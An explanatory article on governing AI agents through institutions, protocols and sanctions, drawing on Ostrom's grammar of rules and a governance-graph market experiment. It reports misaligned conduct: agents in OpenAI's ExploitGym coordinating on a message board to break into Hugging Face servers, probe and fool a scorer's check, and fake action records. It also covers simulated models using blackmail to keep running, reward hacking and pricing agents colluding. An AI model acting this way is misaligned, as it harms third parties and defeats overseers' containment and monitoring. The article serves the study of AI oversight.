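# Governing advanced AI through institutions and protocols

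## AI models, institutions and protocols

The institutional approach to AI safety is the view that safety depends on the rules, enforcers, shared procedures and markets around AI systems, as well as on how developers build and train each system. It draws on economics and political science, where scholars have long studied how people with competing interests come to share water or honour contracts. Computer scientists applied similar ideas to software well before today's chatbots, and the approach's current vocabulary comes from a group of papers published in 2026.

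An AI model is a trained AI system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools with limited human direction. An agent told to buy office chairs might search suppliers' websites, compare prices, fill in an order and pay for it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the research programme that tries to make AI systems behave according to the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and, more broadly, of the people who use or are affected by them.

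Most of that research uses model-level controls, which act on one AI model. The best known is safety training. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) describes one form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a base model on a broad range of text. People then rank its outputs, a second model learns to turn those rankings into a score, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. Pre-release testing is another model-level control. Evaluators give the model harmful requests, or stage a situation in which it could gain from misconduct, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release it.

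### Institutions and protocols

Scholars of institutions use the word to mean shared prescriptions that guide behaviour, whether or not these come with buildings or staff, as Watkins and Westphal (2015) explain in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*. In everyday speech, it means an organisation such as a school or hospital. Chai adopts the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution as a humanly devised constraint that structures human interaction, which covers laws, property rights, customs and the means of enforcing them. For AI safety, it is useful to define an institution more narrowly, as a lasting set of rules and roles that covers who may do what, who checks, and what follows a breach. A village has such an institution if it fines the owner of any animal that tramples the irrigation channels, and has someone to watch the channels and someone to collect the fine.

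A protocol is a shared procedure that lets separate parties interact predictably. The fullest attempt at a definition comes from Summer of Protocols, a research programme with roots in the Ethereum blockchain community. Its paper *The Unreasonable Sufficiency of Protocols* (Rao, Beiko and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol as "a relatively simple and codified set of behaviors" that reliably leads to good-enough outcomes for everyone once enough participants, human or artificial, adopt it. Its everyday example is the agreement about which side of the road to drive on. The paper also defines a protocol as a layer of codified behaviour that allows more complex coordination to develop alongside it, much as a small and rigid set of internet protocols supports an enormous variety of websites and businesses. Both working definitions are broad enough to include dinner etiquette and climate treaties,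 so calling something a protocol gives little indication of whether it will hold.

Traffic also shows how a protocol differs from a law, a standard and an organization. Keeping to one side of the road is a protocol. The statute that makes it compulsory is a law, which police and courts enforce on every driver in the country, including those who never agreed to it. A published specification, such as one for the size and colour of road signs, is a standard even if nobody puts up the signs. The highway agency, with its employees and budget, is an organization. These categories overlap, since engineers publish many protocols as standards and a legislature can make a protocol compulsory. Rao and colleagues tentatively suggest that protocols are more dynamic than typical industry standards, and that they regulate flows of behaviour, whereas a technical platform is a stock of technology.

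### The grammar of institutions

A driver who ignores the protocol risks a collision, but many useful rules have no such automatic penalty. *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), by the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, offers a way to analyze what keeps such rules in force. It treats institutions as enduring regularities of human action structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. Ostrom's 2005 book chapter of the same title divides statements of these rules, norms and strategies into five parts: who the statement applies to, whether they may, must or must not act, what the action or outcome is, when and where the statement applies, and what happens if they don't comply (the "or else"). A statement that doesn't specify who it applies to covers every member of the group, and one that names no conditions applies at all times and places.

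Strategies, norms and rules differ in how many parts they have. Here is one instruction for a purchasing agent in all three forms.

| | Who | May or must | What | When | Or else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The purchasing agent | | gets three quotes | before any order above $5,000 | |
| Norm | The purchasing agent | must | get three quotes | before any order above $5,000 | |
| Rule | The purchasing agent | must | get three quotes | before any order above $5,000 | or else the finance office suspends its permission to spend for 30 days |

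The strategy describes what the agent does and what others have come to expect. Finance staff can plan around it, but an agent that orders after one quote has broken no obligation. Adding "must" makes ordering after one quote a breach. The rule then adds a consequence, which Ostrom counts as real only if three conditions hold. The group must have chosen the consequence through a collective decision, a further rule or norm must permit or require someone to carry it out, and someone must be responsible for monitoring. In this case, the company must have adopted the suspension, the finance office must have the authority to impose it, and a person or program must read the order log. Otherwise, the agent's instructions are only a norm, even if they include the words "or else". Ostrom's conditions don't include government backing, so private bodies can make rules in the full sense.

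Ostrom also uses game theory to express the difference between norms and rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets *c* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A norm changes the payoffs by adding δₒ, the pride or good reputation that comes from obeying, and subtracting δ_b, the guilt or bad reputation that comes from breaking it. Against a cooperating partner, a player now gets *c* + δₒ by cooperating and 1 − δ_b by defecting, so cooperation is the better choice when δₒ + δ_b > 1 − *c*. Under a rule, the defector also loses a fine *f*, but only when the monitor reports the breach and the enforcer acts. If that happens with probability *p*, the condition becomes δₒ + δ_b + *pf* > 1 − *c*. For an agent with nothing like guilt or a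 reputation to protect, δₒ and δ_b are zero, so cooperation is the better choice only when *pf* > 1 − *c*.

Pierucci and colleagues base their case on this point. They class safety training and written prompts as norms, because these tell a model what it must do but attach no formal consequence. They propose adding formal consequences through a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and what moves it from one to another. Their classification is an argument by analogy, and only experiments can settle how firmly a trained disposition holds under pressure. Human institutions also rely heavily on norms. Watkins and Westphal, who conducted 80 interviews and observed more than 50 meetings and workdays at ten groups that restore oak woodland around Chicago, found that norms were common and especially meaningful as guides to what people did. A scheme for agents that relies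 on formal penalties alone would lack that support.

Two of the five parts of a rule, "who" and "what", need extra care with AI. The "who" is difficult because suspending a purchasing agent achieves little if its owner can start an identical copy under a new name. Törnberg (2026) therefore argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that accountability should rest on identifiable human or organizational operators, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. The "what", in Ostrom's grammar, must be an action that is both possible and avoidable. On this reading, payment software that rejects any large order without three attached quotes is not a rule, because it removes the option of disobeying. Designers of AI systems can often choose between penalizing an action after the fact and building a procedure in which it cannot occur.

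### Where the idea applies

Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, uses "institution" loosely to mean the careful engineering of boundaries, rules, incentives and mechanisms, and applies the idea at three levels. The lowest level is a single product. Coding tools can already split a job among several agents, but Krier complains that the top agent is trusted to delegate everything below it. A purchasing tool could have one agent search for suppliers, another fill in the order form, and a third check the quotes without being able to exchange messages with the other two.

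At the second level, one organization runs many such systems. The purchasing agent deals with agents in the legal and finance departments, perhaps from different vendors, and the organization decides which of them may spend money or see confidential files. The third level lies between organizations, where no manager has authority over both sides. A supplier's agent needs reason to believe that the buyer's agent is authorized to commit the buyer's money, and Krier suggests that cryptographic proof can replace trust in the other party's good intentions.

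Public law is a fourth level, which Krier's scheme leaves out. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide who is responsible for an agent's conduct and what companies must disclose. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, imagine governments using their own AI systems at this level, such as a labour department's system that audits a corporation's hiring algorithm for discriminatory effects.

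Product rules, protocols between firms and statutes differ in who can change them and how quickly. As Krier points out, a developer can add a checker or tighten a permission about as fast as making any other software change, without a new training run. A protocol between firms changes only when enough of them adopt the new version, and a statute needs a legislature. Success inside a product is therefore weak evidence about the levels above it. A product's designer controls every agent in it, while an open market will include agents whose owners are careless or hostile.

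The question of who makes the rules arises at all of these levels, and Törnberg approaches it with Ostrom's distinction between three kinds of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, collective-choice rules govern how a group changes its operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who holds that power. In the purchasing example, these would be the three-quote requirement, the finance office's procedure for changing the $5,000 threshold, and the board's decision to put the finance office in charge. Törnberg thinks humans should keep authority over purposes and constraints and leave agents free to act within them.

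### A short history

Researchers studying electronic institutions gave software agents explicit rules before language models could act as agents. Pierucci and colleagues trace their proposal to two decades of this work. Designers used a tool called ISLANDER to specify the roles, rules and permitted interactions of a society of agents. A companion system, AMELI, ran the design, mediating between the agents and applying sanctions for violations. Enforcement did not depend on how the individual agents were programmed, which is also true of the 2026 proposals.

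A second source is Eric Drexler's work on AI services, best known from a 2019 report. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform bounded tasks, rather than the single powerful agent described in much of the earlier safety writing. In a passage that Krier quotes, Drexler observes that plans for large real-world tasks come with budgets, schedules, auditing and regular review, which the AI safety literature seldom mentions.

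In a 2025 essay, Stephen Casper described AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge. He argued that alignment can be enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from complex effects across whole systems and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which dependably produces energy or destroys cities as its users wish, while the lasting danger of war is an institutional problem. He wanted the field to prioritize governmental capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

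Pierucci and colleagues use the phrase "institutional turn" and want to recast AI safety as a problem of mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested actors to a chosen outcome. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) applies the phrase to law and finance. Evans and colleagues use the term "institutional alignment" and take the courtroom as their model, because its roles of judge, attorney and jury work regardless of who fills them. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents should develop, including one that makes agents honour contracts and shared protocols. Chai applies the idea on a smaller scale than any of Krier's levels, to the components inside one AI system, which would compete for computing resources under rules that make aligned behaviour the least demanding option.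 Törnberg treats institutional design as an experimental science and warns that principles from human institutions may fail with agents that people can freely copy or replace.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

These authors agree that institutions matter but disagree about how much they can achieve. The weak claim is that institutions complement aligned models, because developers still need models that behave reliably, but such models are not enough once many agents with many owners interact. Törnberg holds this view, writing that aligning individual models "will not suffice", and so does Krier, who calls model alignment "necessary, but arguably insufficient". *Governance by Design* makes a similar argument about technical security measures.

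The strong claim is that acceptable behavior depends mostly on institutions, so even a badly aligned model behaves acceptably because the rules around it make misconduct unprofitable or impossible. Supporters of this claim tend to qualify it. Pierucci and colleagues come close to it when they seek rules under which compliance is each agent's best response whatever its internal preferences, but they also present their framework as a complement to RLHF. Evans and colleagues also lean toward it, calling institutional alignment an alternative to RLHF, which they think cannot scale to billions of agents. Chai hopes that internal structure will do much of what outside correction does now, but calls such correction indispensable at the current stage and keeps human oversight for unusual cases and gradual drift.

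Casper argues for a version of the strong claim on different grounds. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, objected that technical alignment is still necessary, even if other things are too. Casper replied that we are more likely than not "already sufficiently good at it", though he did not want alignment solutions to disappear. The commenter expected future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder, and much of the dispute depends on whether that forecast is right.

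Casper's position and that of Pierucci and colleagues therefore need different evidence. Casper worries mostly about reckless or malicious people and about effects that no single actor intends, so the record of human institutions with other dangerous technologies is directly relevant. Pierucci and colleagues consider agents that may pursue hidden goals of their own. Their position holds only if monitors can detect what such agents do, and if losing a permission or paying a fine changes how the agents act.

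## Why aligning each AI model may not be enough

The case for adding institutions to aligned AI models rests on five premises. Trained dispositions can fail under pressure. Many parties build agents, and some of those parties will be careless or hostile. Agents that each behave well can still do harm together. Nobody can specify in advance what people want in every case. And developers can change the rules around a model faster than they can retrain it. The premises are largely independent, so if one is wrong, the others can still support the argument. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several of the premises can be checked against the detailed accounts of that incident.

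### Trained dispositions can fail under pressure

Safety training rewards a model for behaving well in the situations the training covers. The model may learn something other than what its developer intended, and the difference may show only when the situation changes. Pierucci and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

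Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which large language models from several leading developers used deception and blackmail when these served an assigned goal or kept the model in operation, even while acknowledging that they were violating policy. They also cite evidence that standard safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour once a model has it, and that models can behave differently in tests and in real use. If so, good test results may not predict how a model will behave in real use.

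All of this evidence comes from particular models and training methods, and one method's failure doesn't show that the next will fail. The researchers designed the blackmail scenarios to apply pressure, and the models tested, such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025. Even Krier, who favours institutional design, is cautiously optimistic that developers will soon curb reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Still, as long as nobody can confirm a model's dispositions by inspecting it, a careful developer will want other safeguards to catch failures.

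### Some builders will be careless or hostile

Better training protects people only from models whose builders use it. Krier expects capable agents to become cheap to train, so that some will come from organizations with bugs in their training, reckless organizations, and people who want a malicious agent. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, considers it almost inevitable that some frontier developers will be malicious or reckless once transformative AI spreads. He adds that progress on alignment, in the sense of getting systems to serve their operators' intentions, can make misuse more harmful, since a system that reliably serves its operator will also serve a criminal.

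Large companies with safety teams also make mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing.

A commenter on Casper's essay replied with a comparison to virology. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but inventing high-containment laboratories still wasn't a waste of time. Some people need to develop safe methods while others persuade or compel laboratories to use them. The same problem affects institutions, because a builder who ignores good training practice may also ignore a shared protocol. A protocol offers protection only if other parties can refuse to deal with agents that don't follow it, or if the law can be enforced against the people who run them.

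### Well-behaved agents can do harm together

Economists have specified precisely when people pursuing separate goals will produce a good result. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade leads to an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Most of economics studies what happens when those conditions fail.

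Suppose two shops each tell a pricing agent to maximize profit. If both agents learn that undercutting starts a price war, customers may end up paying high prices, even though neither owner asked for a cartel and both agents followed their instructions. Pierucci and colleagues cite market simulations in which language-model agents divided up products or competed less without being told to collude. They have also tested sanctions as a way to address this problem.

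*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, applies the same reasoning to resources that agents share, such as tools and decision authority. It warns of free-riding, overuse and cascades of punishment, and recommends testing a model together with the institution it works in. Evaluators would vary the resource, the mix of agents, who enforces the rules and how a group recovers after a breach.

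Whether aligning each model is enough depends largely on what "aligned" means. Pierucci and colleagues define alignment to include the preferences of people whom a system affects. By that definition, an agent that helps keep prices high is not aligned, so the problem is one of training. But a pricing agent that has data only on its own shop's sales may be unable to detect a harmful pattern across the market, so someone has to observe the whole market, as competition authorities do for firms run by people.

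### Nobody can specify everything in advance

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the designer of an AI system to an employer writing a contract. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. The equivalent for a human worker is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims, but economists and legal scholars have recognized for decades that writing one is routinely impossible.

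Even a simple contract has gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or they may foresee it and decide that it isn't worth adding another clause. They may omit a condition because no court could verify it. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide later with better information. People who design rewards for AI systems face most of the same limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

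The comparison's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. Suppose she earns $1 a box and could carry five more boxes in the time the detour takes. Under the written terms alone, she would earn more by walking straight through. But if the vase is worth $200 and she sees a one-in-ten chance of having to pay for it, walking straight through saves her $5 at an expected cost of $20.

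Her contract does not mention that charge. Lawyers call it an implied term, and courts and social norms supply it. A court might order her to pay damages, her employer might dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel ashamed. Because both sides can roughly predict how outsiders would fill the gap, they can safely sign a contract they know is incomplete.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that a designer could simply build the community's norms into the robot, because the right action depends on context. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold supplies that trauma patients urgently need, but the patients may care very much if the vase is sacred to them. People settle such cases through custom, argument and, if necessary, a court.

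This supports the institutional approach less directly than it may seem, because much of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose is a way to build better models. They conclude that alignment will need "normative resources external to the reward structure", but they also want AI systems that can read and predict a community's judgements as the worker does. They think that penalties imposed from outside are difficult to transfer to AI, and suggest building something like her sense of shame into the system. Their paper dates from 2018, and today's language models have learned from a great deal of writing about human norms, so recognizing that the vase matters may be less of a problem than acting on it.

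Rules for agents will have gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall the standard result that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what isn't. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, fines for measurable misconduct could push an agent towards misconduct that monitors can't measure. An institution's advantage is that it can give someone the authority to decide cases nobody foresaw.

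### Rules can change faster than training

Krier compares correcting a model's faults through repeated training to whack-a-mole. Each round is slow and costly, and developers can't easily tell whether it has helped elsewhere. Changing the software around the model is faster. For an agent that cheats on tests, Krier proposes a verifier that accepts an answer only if the record of the agent's actions shows that it found the answer in the intended way.

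Tests that OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack provide some evidence for this premise. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure during one evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This result required no retraining, but it did depend on earlier training, since written instructions help only if a model has learned to follow them.

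A quick fix may also leave the cause of the misconduct in place, so that a capable agent finds a way around the fix. Krier accepts that designers can get the surrounding rules wrong, and that people and agents may learn to game them. A company under commercial pressure can also remove a checker as quickly as it added one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An agent proves its attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the open internet.

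Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's premises with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in public use. A technical report by OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

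The main board began with one agent's request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting on it. A few became coordinators, and one of these sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. The agents used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, and some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the group. METR concluded that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The board's conventions were in effect a protocol that made the agents better at doing harm.

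OpenAI's first public statement described models looking for secret information that would help them cheat. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by other means, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how the flags were obtained. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

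This result is awkward for Krier's verifier because the agents expected a similar check and tried to defeat it. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of actions, although all the examples it found were small trials. Ostrom's condition for a working penalty helps explain the agents' response. An agent with an impossible task would fail whether it worked honestly or the scorer caught it cheating, so it lost nothing by being caught. The test could have deterred such an agent only by giving a higher score to an honest report that the task was impossible than to a detected cheat.

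The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, and the investigators expect that some errors remain in their account.

### Training, containment and organization

There is good evidence that training contributed to the attack. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating, probing of off-limits systems and unauthorized communication had all increased during training. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the hidden original and earned a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The models also rarely gave up. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

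Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, suspects that the models lacked restraint because developers add safety behaviours later in training. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already in public use. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those already active on the board joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that objected to causing unauthorized harm, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few others refused to take part.

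The attack was also a failure of containment. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could reach the same internal service, and they used it to find one another and get onto the internet. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. David Buckley, a professor of cyber-security quoted by Governance Intelligence, concluded that assumptions about containment should be "much stronger than our assumptions about model obedience".

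Finally, people at OpenAI missed chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its evaluations on July 7. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the board was. By July 8, agents had built a new message board.

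OpenAI has since clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Ostrom's grammar, this instruction is a norm because OpenAI describes no penalty for a responder who fails to act.

These explanations are compatible, and the incident provides better evidence on some of the five premises than on others. It shows that trained dispositions failed under pressure and that a leading developer was careless. It gives little evidence about agents with different owners, because one company ran them all, or about well-behaved agents doing harm together, because many of these agents were already trying to cheat. The evidence on speed is mixed. The repairs in early July took two days and failed within another two. However, OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym from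 running entirely on July 20, a day after a new alert. Its changes to training were still in progress in late August.

### The case for better models

Better training might have prevented the attack, because an agent that stopped when its task proved impossible would have had no reason to look for a message board. OpenAI is developing training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and that teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions and stay within their permissions during long tasks.

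Reliable models would also make every outer layer easier to run. Monitors would have fewer real alarms to investigate, and a gap in a sandbox would matter less if few agents looked for one. The models used for oversight also need to be reliable, because people will need AI to watch large groups of fast agents. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts even though agents running on that model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

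No one yet knows whether OpenAI's new training will work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover these questions, so the explanation that training caused the misbehaviour rests mainly on OpenAI's analysis of its own models.

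Some critics go further and expect alignment to change the institutional problem itself. One commenter told Casper that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so AI systems far more capable than humans would make most of today's institutional problems obsolete within a few decades. Casper doubted that AI would become so powerful that normal human institutions would lose control. If the commenter is right, the most important task for today's institutions is to help people reach that point with AI they can trust.

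### Which conclusion the premises support

The five premises support the weak claim that institutions complement aligned models. The number of builders and the harms that agents can cause together support it most strongly, because both problems would remain even if one developer learned to train its own models well. The fallibility of training and the speed of outside controls are good reasons to have backup now, but they may matter less as training improves. Incomplete specification is a reason to improve both models and institutions.

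These premises don't provide enough evidence for the strong claim that good rules can make even badly aligned models behave acceptably. The Hugging Face agents expected a check on their conduct and treated it as an obstacle. Better institutions might have given them a reason to stop, but that wouldn't show whether any institution would restrain more capable agents.

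## Rules and sanctions enforced while agents run

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had nothing to lose by being caught. In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues published the governance graph, which they designed to penalize misconduct while agents are running. In a companion paper, they tested one such graph on agents that ran competing firms in a simulated market.

### How a governance graph works

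A governance graph consists of a set of standings, a set of permitted moves between them, and a function δ that maps an agent's current standing and an observed signal to its next standing. In the simulated market, δ(Active, evidence of collusion) = Warning, so a firm in good standing that appears to be colluding receives a warning. Further evidence against a warned firm leads to a fine.

Before any agent acts, the system publishes a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists every standing an agent can have, every move between standings, and the size and length of every penalty. The entries follow Ostrom's grammar, including the "or else" that states the consequence of breaking a rule. In the market, the central rule is that each firm must choose its quantities independently, or else it moves from Active to Warning.

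A detector, which Pierucci and colleagues call the Oracle, then looks for breaches. It uses information every firm can see, such as quantities and market shares, and has no access to the agents' reasoning. It opens a case when firms change their output in step, when their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds, when one firm dominates the market for a good, or when a firm concentrates on a single good. The detector is ordinary software with fixed thresholds, so an agent can't persuade it as it might persuade a language model. But an agent may learn to stay just below a threshold.

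A separate enforcer, the Controller, acts on the case. It checks that the manifest allows the move from the firm's current standing and that any cooldown, a minimum wait before the same move can happen again, has ended. A warning costs the firm nothing directly, a fine takes part of its profit, and a suspension stops its production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The Controller can impose only penalties that the manifest lists.

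A firm can return to Active from any penalized standing. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the signs of market division have faded, and it can use the credit to lower its fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits.

The system records every case, move and payment in a log that it can add to but not edit. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the manifest, so an auditor can check a fine against the version of the rules in force at the time. At the start of a round, each agent reads a notice drawn from the log. The notice gives both firms' standings, the penalties that may follow, and advice on how to recover.

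### Two-state and graduated designs

The smallest graph that Pierucci and colleagues describe has two standings, Active and Suspended. Its designer chooses about three settings: what counts as a violation, how long a suspension lasts, and what a suspended agent may not do. Even a simple agent can predict the consequences, and an auditor can check the whole scheme quickly. However, a minor pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a deliberate cartel. Cautious agents may avoid legitimate competition as a result, while aggressive ones may accept occasional suspensions as a normal part of doing business.

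Adding a Warning standing raises the number of settings to about nine. From a warning, the agent learns that its conduct has attracted attention, and overseers learn which agents to watch more closely. A four-standing design adds fines and separate routes to recovery, and has at least eighteen settings. The market experiment used this design plus a brief Credited standing for firms recovering from a fine.

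Graduated penalties reduce the harm from a detector's mistakes, because a false alarm produces a warning instead of a suspension. However, a real first offence also brings only a warning. An agent that expects to stay in a market for years has reason to care about a warning, but one that will leave after three rounds may not. Pierucci and colleagues accept that no design suits every setting. In content moderation, for example, gradual escalation may allow irreversible harm before a serious penalty applies.

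Suspending one seller in a market with only two gives the other a temporary monopoly. A regulator that wants to protect buyers might therefore prefer a heavy fine.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that governance graphs also have an advantage in large groups. Checking *N* agents for harmful combinations means examining *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. They argue that a graph needs checking only once, after which the work of tracking each agent's standing grows in proportion to *N*. This leaves out some of the work, because the graph may need rechecking when the agents change. The check must confirm that sanctions exceed the gain from breaking the rules, and that gain depends on which agents are present and how well they can hide. A detector that looks for firms moving in step must also compare them with one another.

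### When a sanction deters

Mechanism design provides a simple account of why an agent would comply. Let *u* be what an agent earns from an action, and *S* the sanction for that action. Under the institution, its payoff becomes

*u′* = *u* − *S*,

where *S* is zero for permitted actions. Suppose every agent is complying, and one of them could gain Δ*u* by breaking the rule. If *S* is greater than the largest such gain available to any agent, each possible breach leaves the agent that commits it worse off. Compliance is then a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own conduct.

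This result assumes that a sanction always follows a breach, and it covers only an agent breaking the rule alone, not several breaking it together as in a cartel. There may also be equilibria in which agents do not comply.

For the market experiment, Pierucci and colleagues therefore compare a firm's profit when it colludes with its profit when it competes, and allow for imperfect detection. If *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, their condition for deterrence is

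*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This is Ostrom's condition for an agent without guilt or a reputation to protect.

Suppose a firm earns $1,500 a round by colluding and $1,000 by competing, so it gains $500 by colluding. The experiment sets fines at 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200.

| Fine rate | Fine on $1,500 | Detection probability needed to deter |
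|---|---:|---:|
| 35% | $525 | about 95% |
| 75% | $1,125 | about 44% |
| 100% | $1,500 | about 33% |

The lowest fine deters firms only if the detector catches almost every violation. Most of the deterrence has to come from the higher penalties, which a firm faces only after repeated violations.

Delay weakens all three. If the firm colludes for five rounds before its first fine, it has already gained $2,500. A fine of 100% of one round's profit would still leave it $1,000 ahead, unless further fines followed. The published condition weighs one round's gain against the chance of detection over a monitoring period, so it understates the sanction needed when that period covers several rounds.

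A sanction that grows with the accumulated harm deals with this more directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on a formal model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a cartel faces both fixed fines and damages based on the overcharge. The damages lower the price on which the cartel eventually settles. Fixed fines alone do not change it, because a cartel that will pay the same fine at any price has no reason to charge less. The governance graph's fines fall between the two. They rise with profit, but they also take profit that the firm would have earned by competing, and they don't include the overcharge from earlier rounds.

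### The Cournot experiment

In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the price of each good falls as its total output rises. Pierucci and colleagues used two firms and two goods. One firm could make the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Neither could make more than 100 units a round. They based the set-up on Lin and colleagues' 2024 study of market division.

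Under the study's demand and cost figures, if the firms compete, each sells about 47 units of the good it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, at about $63 each, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper good, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. The gain of about $356 is smaller relative to profit than in the example above, so the three fines would deter at detection probabilities of about 56%, 26% and 20%.

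A language model ran each firm and was told to maximize the firm's long-run profit. It could see the last 30 rounds and keep private notes, but it could not send messages to its rival. Pierucci and colleagues tested six pairings of models. In three, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three, the firms used two different models from this group.

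Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime. In the ungoverned regime, firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on coordinated output and market division and a mention that monitoring was possible, but no penalty. In the third, firms were subject to the governance graph, with its notices, fines and suspensions.

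Pierucci and colleagues scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion) by comparing two measures, concentration and specialization, with their levels under competition. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in a good, which is 0.5 when two firms share the market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. Specialization measures how unevenly a firm splits its production between the two goods. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm's specialization is more than two and a half times the competitive level.

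| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialization above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |
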